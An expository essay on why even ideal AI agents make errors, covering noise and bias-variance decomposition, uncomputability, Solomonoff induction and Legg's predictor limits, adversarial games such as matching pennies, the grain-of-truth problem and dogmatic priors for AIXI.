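# Sources of irreducible error for arbitrarily capable AI agents

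## What makes an error irreducible?

Irreducible error is the error that remains after the best possible use of a given body of information and a given amount of computation. The term comes from statistics, where it means the part of a prediction's error that no choice of method can remove. It applies to any agent, meaning any system that acts on its environment based on what it observes there, such as a person, a company or an AI system. A better reasoner in the same position would avoid mistakes caused by poor reasoning, but not those that happen because the evidence that would settle the question no longer exists or the calculation would take longer than anyone can wait.

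The distinction matters because some plans for keeping powerful AI systems safe assume near-perfect competence, meaning that the systems' errors of fact, inference or judgement are rare or mild enough to ignore. Whether that assumption can hold depends on how much error remains when the reasoning is as good as it can be.

### A coin that lands heads 70% of the time

Suppose an agent knows that a coin lands heads on 70% of flips and knows nothing else about the next one. Its best policy is to guess heads every time, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. An agent that instead guesses heads on 70% of flips and tails on the rest, to match the coin, will be wrong 42% of the time.

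The agent can also state a probability, and then it needs a score. For yes-or-no events the Brier score, which Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give as a standard example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Lower is better. If the agent states a probability $q$ of heads, its expected score is

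$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = 0.21 + (q-0.7)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the agent states exactly 70%, which leaves an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.25, and a forecast of certain heads has 0.30. Log loss, another common score, is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the agent gave to what actually happened. An agent that states 70% has a loss of about 0.51 bits for each head and 1.74 for each tail, or about 0.88 bits on average. That average is the coin's entropy. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that entropy is also a lower bound on the average length of a code for the outcomes. No code can record a thousand such flips in fewer than about 881 bits on average.

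(Such coins are rarer than textbooks suggest. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, note that physical models rule out a biased coin unless someone bends it or lets it spin on the ground. Spinning does work: the statistician Persi Diaconis told Science News that a penny spun on its edge lands tails about 80% of the time.)

### Noise, bias and variance

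Usually nobody tells the agent the 70%, and it has to estimate the figure from past flips. Its expected squared error, averaged over all the sets of past flips it might have seen, then splits into three terms:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Noise is the scatter of the outcomes around their true average, here 0.21. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average of the agent's estimates. Variance is how much those estimates vary from one set of data to the next.

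With ten past flips, an agent that reports the observed frequency has no bias and a variance of 0.021, for a total error of 0.231. Another agent adds five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails to the record before calculating the frequency. Its estimates average 60%, so its squared bias is 0.01, but its variance falls to about 0.005 and its total error to about 0.225. The second agent's error is lower on this coin, but it would be much higher than the first agent's on a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. The imaginary flips are a simple case of a prior, the probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it sees the data. This prior gives more probability to coins that are close to fair.

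Greater capability can shrink bias and variance but not noise. According to Haußmann and colleagues, better optimisation removes errors caused by unstable training, and more data removes errors caused by a small sample. Neither remedy helps if the model is misspecified, meaning that the truth lies outside the set of hypotheses the learner can represent. In that case, only a wider set of hypotheses or better assumptions will help.

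The textbook habit of calling only the noise "irreducible" is too narrow for an agent that cannot get more data. If every possible bias of the coin was equally likely beforehand, then after ten flips no method whatever can average less than 1/72, or about 0.014, above the noise. An eleventh flip would lower that figure, but thinking harder about the first ten would not. (The same split has lately served to describe the mistakes of AI models, in Hägele, Gema and colleagues' *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), though *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) argues that the metric there books some errors wholly as variance.)

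### Why the floor moves

The 0.21 floor applies only to an agent that knows nothing about the individual flip. Suppose a camera at the launch lets the agent distinguish two equally common kinds of throw, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 50% of the time. The coin still lands heads on 70% of flips overall, but the best expected Brier score drops to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25.

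Real flips behave this way. Bartoš and colleagues describe a coin flip as a deterministic process that looks random because of small differences at the launch. They collected 350,757 flips from 48 people, and the coin landed on the side it started from 50.8% of the time. Knowing the starting side therefore lowers the error floor for a fair coin only slightly, from 0.25 to about 0.2499. Knowing who is flipping can help more, since one participant's coins landed on the starting side in 60.1% of 2,800 flips. Controlling the launch removes the error. Engineers at Harvard built Diaconis a mechanical flipper, and Texas Public Radio's *The not so random coin toss* (2004) reports that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands the same way.

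Statisticians call uncertainty "aleatoric" when they attribute it to chance and "epistemic" when they attribute it to missing knowledge. The border between the two depends on the model. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes two schools of thought on where to draw it. One counts as aleatoric all uncertainty that the chosen class of models cannot remove, while the other excludes whatever a richer class would explain. Some physical randomness may remain however rich the model is. Haußmann and colleagues contrast a die roll, which enough microscopic detail would make predictable, with radioactive decay, which standard quantum mechanics treats as fundamentally random.

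More data reduces uncertainty only if it bears on the question. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixes the answer to every type B question. Answers to type A questions are fair coin flips, whatever the hidden bit. An agent that must predict a type B answer faces one full bit of uncertainty, however many type A answers it has seen. A single type B answer removes that uncertainty. Young concludes that an uncertainty is reducible only relative to a way of gathering data. Phrases like "with enough data" can therefore mislead when they don't specify the kind of data.

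Computing power moves the floor too. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits. Finzi and colleagues use it to show that randomness depends on the observer. With a strong generator, an observer who lacks the seed and has only a realistic amount of computing time can predict the next digit no better than chance, to within a negligible margin. An observer with enough time can try every seed until one reproduces the string, and from then on predicts perfectly. Both have the same data. (That strong generators exist is a conjecture, though cryptography relies on it.)

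### What no program can do

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow. A function is computable if some program finishes and gives the right output for every input. The digits of π are computable, even though they look patternless. Most infinite strings of digits are not computable, because we can number all the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many strings to number this way.

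The best-known task that no program can do is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's proof starts by assuming that some program H always answers correctly. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answers about it. H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption, so H cannot exist.

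This theorem rules out only a single method that correctly determines, for every program, whether it stops. The question is easy to answer for many particular programs, and anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem says that if a set of axioms is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), can be listed by a program, and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some statement in its language can be neither proved nor disproved from it. Adding axioms can settle that statement, but the enlarged set leaves others unsettled. The theorem is closely related to the unsolvability of the halting problem, because if such a set proved only truths and settled every question of arithmetic, a program could solve the halting problem by searching through its proofs. *Dual Computational Horizons*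 (Ganguly, 2025) stresses that incompleteness does not depend on an agent's computing power, and sets it beside a separate limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast a chaotic system.

### Three readings of "arbitrarily capable"

Whether such theorems limit an "arbitrarily capable" agent depends on what the phrase means. It can mean unlimited computation, including infinite calculations. Such an agent could settle the halting problem by running a program forever and looking at the result. No computer can do this, though much theory implicitly assumes it. The phrase can also mean any finite amount of computation, without limit. An agent like this can break every pseudorandom generator by trying all the seeds, but it is still a program, so Turing's proof applies to it. Or the phrase can mean whatever computation physics allows. A 256-bit seed has about $10^{77}$ possible values, and unless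 there is a shortcut, no machine anyone could build would be able to try them all.

The most useful sense of "arbitrarily capable" for AI is close to the physical one. It describes an agent whose skill and resources can grow without a fixed limit, but which remains a computable system inside the physical world. Five sources of error affect such an agent.

- Chance and imperfect measurement leave outcomes open even to an agent with the right model.
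- Limited data can fit several hypotheses that disagree about something that matters.
- Computation has a cost, and for some problems the exact answer is too expensive to reach.
- Logic leaves questions that no single program answers in every case and no single set of axioms settles.
- Other agents adapt to what they expect the agent to do, which can spoil any prediction it makes of them.

| Source of error | Unlimited computation | Any finite amount | Whatever physics allows |
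|---|---|---|---|
| Chance and measurement | remains | remains | remains |
| Data | remains | remains | remains |
| Computation | gone | gone, given long enough | remains |
| Logic | gone for questions about ordinary programs | remains | remains |
| Other agents | remains | remains | remains |

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) classifies limits differently. It surveys theorems and conjectures about what AI cannot do and sorts them by mechanism into five classes. "Deduction" contains Gödel's and Turing's theorems, along with Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result from halting to other questions about what programs do. "Indistinguishability" covers cases where different causes produce the same data, so no amount of data can tell them apart. "Induction" covers the step from finite experience to a general model, and "intractability" covers limits set by the amount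 of computation a problem requires. "Tradeoffs" includes Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule has all of a short list of desirable properties. The paper also separates limits on formal, symbolic systems from limits on systems that learn from data.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey has no separate class for chance, probably because it collects tasks that cannot be done at all, whereas randomness only adds some error to tasks that can. Trade-offs are hardly errors, since an agent that cannot satisfy two conflicting demands has not got anything wrong. Other agents appear under induction, based on a result about games where players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Even perfectly rational players can be impossible to predict in these games, because each one's choices feed back into the other's. For a newcomer, the survey's most useful feature may be its column on whether each result has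 been proven. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the classical theorems as proven, but they list the "unexplainability" of AI decisions as unproven and accept a published proof that AI is uncontrollable only "under degenerate conditions". They describe their own three additions as having proof sketches.

### False beliefs, worse actions and harm

An error can be a false belief, a worse action than one that was available, or actual harm, and none of these guarantees the others. Suppose an agent thinks the 70% coin lands heads 60% of the time. Offered a bet at even odds, it backs heads, as it would have if it had known the truth, so the false belief doesn't change its action. If the odds instead made heads worth backing only when its chance was above 65%, the false belief would lead the agent to decline a bet it should have taken. How much harm follows depends on the stakes, which might be a penny.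 Harm can also occur without any mistake, since an agent that knows the coin's true chance of heads and correctly bets on heads still loses three times in ten.

Safety definitions tend to describe outcomes. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic outcome for a system as any state from which it cannot return to its desired states. The definition does not include what anyone believed before the system reached that state.

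An agent can make errors and still have what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls epistemic efficiency. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, calls an agent epistemically efficient, relative to some observer and within some domain, if the observer cannot predict the direction of its mistakes. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But a human should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could use any reasoning that revealed the overestimate to correct it. Share prices are a rough precedent. They are often wrong, sometimes by a lot, yet almost nobody can reliably predict a month ahead which large companies' shares will move by 10%, or in which direction.

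The agent that forecasts 70% on every flip is efficient in this sense relative to anyone who knows no more than it does. Such observers can be sure that about three in ten of its guesses will be wrong, but they can't tell which ones. Someone who watches the launch can predict better, so the agent is not efficient relative to that person. The argument therefore requires the agent to have at least the observer's information and reasoning ability. Arbital explicitly states part of this requirement, that the agent must always be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that humans use.

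Instrumental efficiency is the counterpart for action. An agent has it if the observer can never think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it chose. A modern chess program already qualifies for an ordinary player, so when one of its moves looks like a blunder, the player has reason to doubt their own reading of the board. In the comments under the entry, one critic objects that few arguments about superintelligence need such a strong property, since people usually mean systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, not all. The reply is that efficiency is indeed often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires, but is still something to expect from enough raw cognitive power.

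## What would the best possible predictor still get wrong?

The agent with the 70% coin had only one number to learn, but an agent that has to predict the world at large does not know what kind of rule to look for. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is the standard theoretical model of ideal learning in that situation. It predicts by considering every rule a computer could follow, giving more weight to shorter ones. It still makes mistakes, and no machine can run it.

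### Every program is a hypothesis

The data arrive as a string of 0s and 1s, and the predictor must give a probability for the next digit. It starts with all the programs that print digits, in a fixed programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. This restriction keeps the programs' total weight from exceeding 1 when each program of n bits is given a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit program, for example, has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. As digits arrive, the predictor drops every program whose output disagrees with them. Its probability that the next digit will be 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs whose next digit is 1.

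Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs remain. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 25 bits long and prints 010101 followed by only 1s. The shorter program gets $2^{15}$, or 32,768, times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor assigns a probability of about 99.997% to the next bit being 0.

The list can also include programs that print a probability for each digit, which lets the predictor learn about coins. When a digit arrives, the predictor multiplies each such program's weight by the probability the program gave to that digit.

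The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million 0s have low complexity, and so do the first million digits of π, but most strings of a million digits can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. With little data, though, the choice of language can affect the predictions, as any choice of prior can.

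### A limit on the total error

The environment is whatever produces the agent's observations and responds to its actions. Let $K$ be its complexity, here the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the right probability for every digit. The predictor's list includes that program with a weight of $2^{-K}$. The predictor's probability for any string of data is a weighted sum of the programs' probabilities, so it is at least $2^{-K}$ times the true probability. Each halving of probability adds one bit of log loss, so the predictor's total log loss is on average at most $K$ bits more than that of an agent that knew the environment's rule from the start, however long the data go on.

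A limit on squared error follows. If the true probability of a 1 is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, then by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality the forecast costs at least $2(q-p)^2/\ln 2$ bits more than the truth would, on average. Adding up over all time gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[(q_t-p_t)^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K\;\approx\;0.35\,K.$$

For a 1,000-bit environment, the total squared error is at most about 347, which is enough for nearly 35,000 forecasts that are each off by ten percentage points. For the 70% coin, this total includes only the $(q-0.7)^2$ terms from the Brier score. It excludes the noise from the coin itself, which adds an average of 0.21 on every flip, no matter how many flips the predictor has seen.

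In a deterministic environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the best possible predictor can give a probability of 0.1% to what then happens at most about 100 times. Each such forecast adds about 10 bits of log loss, and the total can't exceed about 1,000 bits.

The limit leaves open when they come. Take an environment that produces a million 0s and then only 1s. Its program needs about 20 bits to store the number a million, and not much else. By the millionth 0, the predictor is all but certain of another one, and it is wrong. A few bits are also enough to name far larger numbers, such as 10 to the power of a trillion, so a simple environment can behave one way for longer than any agent will exist and then change. An agent that has predicted well for years cannot tell from the limit whether its errors are behind it. (The limit also assumes that some program describes the environment.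 If none does, the predictor is misspecified like any other.)

No program can carry out the calculation exactly, either. It would have to determine which programs will ever print a string that matches the data. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print the right string later, and the halting problem again rules out a general way to tell whether it will. A computer can run more programs for longer, and its running total will rise toward the true weight, but there is no general way to tell how far off the total still is.

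### The sequence that does the opposite

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considered how close a program can come to Solomonoff's ideal if it has unlimited time, memory and data. He counted a program as having learned a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made the last one.

For any program that predicts binary sequences, there is a sequence on which it is wrong at every step. The first digit is the opposite of what the program predicts with no data, and each later digit is the opposite of what it predicts from the digits before it. Running the program and flipping each prediction generates this sequence, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the program.

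A sequence that defeats one predictor may be easy for others to predict. For example, a program might guess whichever digit, 0 or 1, has been more common so far, and guess 0 when they are tied. Every guess is wrong if each digit in the sequence is the opposite of the program's guess. The program first guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0. The digits are now tied, so it guesses 0 again and the next digit is 1. This continues as 101010..., an alternating pattern simple enough for a child to predict.

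Guessing at random can raise the predictor's accuracy to about half, the same as tossing a coin, but no higher. The recipe can simulate the predictor to estimate how likely it is to guess each digit, then write down the less likely one. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this only because it is not computable. The sequence that does the opposite of its guesses is not computable either, so it lies outside the set of environments that the predictor can learn.

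These failures depend on both the predictor and the sequence. For any computable sequence, a predictor that contains the program for that sequence can run it and get every digit right. Very simple predictors can also learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no more errors once a sequence becomes all 0s, however complex the earlier digits were.

### Why strong predictors are long

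Legg shows that no short program can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ bits. It does not learn the sequence that does the opposite of its guesses, so that sequence must have a complexity above $n$. But that sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's own complexity must be about $n$ or more.

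A predictor of roughly that length exists. For $n = 1{,}000$ it needs about 1,021 bits plus a fixed overhead. Most of these bits store a single number, the count of programs up to 1,000 bits long that print forever. The predictor runs all these programs side by side and waits until that many of them have printed enough digits. Late enough in the sequence, only the programs that print forever will have printed that many digits, and the predictor copies one that matches the data. No general method can calculate the stored number, because it would settle which programs run forever. More data about the sequence would not reveal it either, so someone has to build it in.

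Gödel's theorem then limits what anyone can prove about such predictors. Given a consistent set of axioms and a large $n$, we can write a program that searches through all proofs until it finds one showing that some particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity $n$, then prints that predictor. The program is short because it contains little more than the axioms and $n$, and writing down $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits. If it ever succeeded, a short program would have printed something whose complexity is at least about $n$, which is impossible once $n$ is large enough. So although such predictors exist, no one can prove from these axioms that a particular predictor is one of them. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits, or a line or two of text, for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language. He concludes that beyond this point, developing very general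 predictors has to be mainly experimental.

The theorem blocks proofs that a predictor learns every sequence up to some level, but proofs about narrower classes remain possible. Legg proves that a single short program learns every sequence whose $n$th digit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute, apart perhaps from some early digits. That covers practically anything a physical machine could print. The sequences that defeat all short predictors therefore take so much computation to produce that nobody will encounter one.

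Legg's short program is too slow to be useful, however. To make roughly its hundredth guess, it has to run about $2^{100}$ programs for about $2^{100}$ steps each, or some $10^{60}$ steps in all. Predictors that finish in time to be useful are much weaker, and the sequence that defeats any one of them takes little compute to generate, since each digit requires only running the predictor once and flipping its guess.

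### Who would produce such a sequence?

Even an agent that predicts as well as possible can be wrong about an opponent whose behaviour depends on what they expect the agent to do. Someone who knows exactly how a tax office chooses returns to audit can file the kind of return it never picks. The opponent needs a good model of the agent and enough computing power to run it before the agent acts, which is easiest for someone who has a copy of the agent's program. Most of nature, such as the weather, does not depend on predictions about it, at least not in a way designed to make them wrong.

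Matching pennies is the simplest game of this kind. Players A and B each lay down a penny at the same moment, heads or tails up. If the pennies match, A wins a dollar from B, and if they differ, B wins a dollar from A. Suppose A plays heads 70% of the time and B knows it. B will play tails every time, and A will match in only 30% of rounds, for an average loss of 40 cents. In general, if A plays heads with probability $p$ and B replies as well as possible, A's average result is $-|2p-1|$ dollars. A does best by playing heads exactly half the time, which brings the average to zero, and the same holds for B.

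When both players in matching pennies choose heads or tails by tossing a coin, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only their own strategy. Each correctly gives the other a 50% chance of showing heads, but still guesses the actual penny wrong half the time. Becoming cleverer wouldn't help either player, because neither knows the result of the other's coin toss.

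### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

When matching pennies is played for a dollar, both players can work out the equilibrium in advance. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) replaces the dollar with prizes, and each player knows their own tastes but not the other's. If both pennies show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. They play once a day.

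A strictly rational player randomises only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them, and otherwise chooses the better one. Suppose that after ten rounds B thinks there is a 12.7% chance that A will play heads. B will randomise only if B's tastes for cones, chips, cokes and shakes make heads and tails equally good at exactly that probability. Ten rounds can be played in only finitely many ways, so B could have reached only finitely many forecasts. Because tastes vary continuously, the chance that they exactly match one of those forecasts is zero, and the same is true in every other round.

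Both players therefore choose a definite side. If both also forecast well, each is nearly certain of what the other will do, so the one who expects to lose switches sides, which makes the other's forecast wrong.

This argument assumes that the players care only about the current round. Foster and Young prove a version of it for players who plan ahead, hold any prior beliefs and learn in any way they like from each other's moves. Suppose both forecast well over a long stretch. One player's gain is nearly the other's loss, and each can secure a result close to zero by playing fifty-fifty, so neither can expect to gain much. If either leaned heavily towards one side, the other would foresee it and profit. So both must randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires a balance that almost no tastes provide. With probability one, therefore, at least one player never learns to predict.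 According to the 2001 journal abstract, forecasts differ substantially from the true probabilities "a positive fraction of the time", which does not mean that every forecast is bad.

The result requires players to maximise expected value exactly. A player willing to give up a tiny amount of it could randomise anyway, and the argument would fail. An outsider may also see patterns that the players miss. Foster and Young mention a simple learning rule under which each player assumes that the other's past frequencies will continue. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies then settle at the equilibrium, although the players never learn to predict the next move.

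*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that predicting well and acting well can conflict even when the players know each other's payoffs. In the paper, each player has some standard set of strategies in mind, such as all those that a program below a certain length can carry out. Ideally, a player could learn to predict any opponent who uses a strategy from this set, and the player's own best strategy would also belong to it. In many games, including matching pennies, no set that treats the players and their actions evenhandedly has both properties.

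The reason resembles Legg's recipe. For any strategy of A's that does not randomise, B has a strategy that beats it in every round, and because B's strategy is a trivial variation on A's, it belongs to the set too. If A could learn to predict B's strategy, A would stop losing to it, so A's original strategy would not have been the best one. So if A's strategy is the best one given A's beliefs, A must be convinced that B will never use the strategy that beats it. The same argument covers strategies that randomise, since a random mixture can be a best reply only if each definite strategy in it is also one. A player who can predict everything in the set therefore needs a strategy more complicated than anything in it.

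Nachbar claims that rational players can fail to predict each other even when they form beliefs cautiously, not that they must fail. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) later extended the result to a large class of games. Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that the result requires too much, because players need to learn to predict only opponents who are playing well. In many coordination games, an opponent who keeps frustrating the other player also hurts himself, so a rational player need never learn to predict such behaviour. Norman shows that learning can succeed in many of these games. In matching pennies, an opponent wins by frustrating the other player, so the impossibility result still holds.

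### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict each other, and end up close to a Nash equilibrium, if each player's prior gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. They called this small probability a grain of truth. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who consider every strategy in the set possible.

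Small sets of strategies that contain their own best replies are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players can each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the game repeats forever, and each player believes the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so the set contains its own best replies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that this is no longer true if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

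A predictor that considers a large set of environments usually has to be more powerful than the environments it predicts. AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the clearest case. It extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. AIXI gives every computable environment a weight that falls with the length of its program, updates the weights as observations and rewards come in, and at each step chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. But AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among the environments it considers, and the guarantees of Solomonoff induction do not apply there.

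Leike and colleagues solved the problem with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program prints 1 with a probability above a given threshold, and that second program may itself query the oracle. This could lead to the same contradiction as the program D in Turing's proof, because a program could check whether it is more likely to print 1 or 0 and then print the less likely digit. The reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it may return a random answer when the probability is exactly at the threshold. Here, as in matching pennies, the solution is a fair coin flip. The program then prints each digit half the time, so its probability of printing 1 is exactly at the threshold of one half, and the random answer is consistent.

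Programs with access to such an oracle can carry out every computable strategy, as well as the best replies to beliefs about the whole set of strategies that such programs can carry out. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, used this to complete the solution for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, which the 2016 paper had not fully proved. In a known repeated game, players with these beliefs eventually get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. Nachbar's theorem does not rule out this solution because some strategies in the set randomise in a way that no deterministic strategy in the set can imitate. Foster and Young's theorem does not rule it out because the payoffs cannot be arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can adjust a player's beliefs until heads and tails are worth exactly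 the same.

When players do not know what game they are in, beliefs of this kind are not enough to bring them close to equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who each believe that any departure from their present routine will bring zero reward forever. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. Each could win every round by changing, but their beliefs stop them from trying. Players who use Thompson sampling do explore enough to end up close to equilibrium. Each picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again.

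A program can approximate some reflective oracles better and better, but it can't determine how good its approximation is, so again there is no way to tell when it will be good enough. The solution also requires all the players to use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it "hard to see" how one could justify this assumption. Even then, an equilibrium may not be a good outcome. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two agents using Thompson sampling need not end up cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round learn to play close to fifty-fifty. Each player can then forecast the other's probabilities almost perfectly, but can predict which side of the penny will show no better than by guessing.

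### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI also leaves itself out of its model of the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and is not part of the simulation. A real agent is part of the world it predicts, and the same physics produces both its observations and its actions. The most direct fix is to treat actions and observations as one sequence and apply Solomonoff's method to all of it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

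They show that the repair can fail in about the easiest environment there is, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its own choice back as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably certain that the reward will match the action. The trouble comes from programs that stop printing, which leave the predictor's probabilities adding up to less than 1. If one rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, the predictor does learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think the same is unlikely to hold for environments with chance in them, though the question is open. The damaging action sequences are not computable, and nobody has shown that joint AIXI would ever choose one. The proof establishes that an ideal predictor can lose its guarantee when it has to predict itself as well, which is some way short of showing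 that such an agent would behave badly. (Whether an agent can trust its own reasoning is a separate problem.)

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles to build an ideal agent whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. Its prior has the "grain of truth" property, meaning it assigns nonzero probability to the true universe, so several such agents can form consistent predictions of one another.

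Self-prediction also changes what these agents do. If an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, its own choice is evidence of what the copy will choose. An agent that reasons this way cooperates because it expects the copy to cooperate too, whereas defection is the rational choice in ordinary game theory. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts as well as possible given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. The proof applies to ideal agents with access to an oracle, but it suggests that similarity makes other agents easier to predict when interests are aligned. Similarity doesn't help in matching pennies, because the player who loses on a match will want to switch if it expects its copy to make the same choice.

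### Being unpredictable is not the same as winning

In matching pennies, a player can limit the losses from such errors by choosing each side with a fair coin flip, which wins half the rounds on average whatever the opponent has worked out. The opponent from Legg's proof, who beats a deterministic guesser every time, can only break even against this player. Each flip must stay hidden from the opponent until both pennies are down. A pseudorandom generator is good enough against an opponent who lacks the seed, but one who has copied the agent's memory, including the seed, will win every round.

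Playing safe with a fair coin gives up the chance to win more than half the rounds. If B plays heads 70% of the time, A could win 70% of rounds by always playing heads. Nachbar similarly replies to the idea that randomising solves the problem by pointing out that avoiding a bad result is not the same as getting the best one. A player who knows the opponent is weaker has good reason to stop using the coin and exploit the pattern, though the opponent may have created the pattern to lure the player into a predictable response.

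The ceiling also depends on the game. In matching pennies, the guaranteed average is zero. Suppose instead that an intruder tries one of ten doors each night and a guard can watch only one. A guard who always watches the same door will stop nobody once the intruder notices. Choosing a door at random stops one attempt in ten, or two in ten with a second guard at another door. If the intruder also chooses at random, greater intelligence can't improve on these rates.

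## What can observation and experiment fail to settle?

If an intruder chooses doors at random, a guard can't learn to predict which one he will use. Most of the world offers more to learn, but an agent's data can still fit several hypotheses that disagree about something important. Philosophers call this underdetermination. A more intelligent agent will think of more hypotheses that fit, which can make it less certain. Sometimes an experiment could decide between them, but for some questions no such experiment exists, and some experiments are too dangerous to run.

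### The language behind the prior

Solomonoff induction gives more weight to shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. After the data 010101, a 10-bit program that alternates forever outweighs a 25-bit program that switches to all 1s. In a language with a built-in instruction for the switch, the lengths could be reversed. An agent using that language would then be 99.997% sure, from the same data, that the next digit is a 1.

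For an agent that only predicts, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, because the next digit arrives whatever the agent guessed and eliminates one of the two programs. An agent that acts has no such guarantee, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly the choice of language can affect the ideal agent AIXI.

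"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a "dogmatic prior" that can make an agent follow any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as never leaving a certain room. The prior includes a hypothesis about a punishing world. As long as the agent stays in the room, this world behaves just as the agent's other hypotheses jointly predict, but if the agent ever leaves, it receives zero reward forever. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the punishing world gets 100/101 of the weight while the other hypotheses share the remaining 1/101. Leaving then has an expected value of at most 1/101, even if the other hypotheses predict perfect rewards outside. The agent will stay as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 in the room.

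The punishing-world hypothesis and the others make the same predictions about the room, so nothing the agent sees there changes their relative weights. The agent's forecasts of what will happen to it become very accurate, and its one mistake is about something it never does. The two matching pennies players who would not depart from their routines had beliefs of this kind.

In a task that pays one point for each correctly predicted digit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, it predicts well, because the threat of later punishment doesn't deter it. The choice of language also affects a proposed measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Leike and Hutter prove that in some languages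 an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum.

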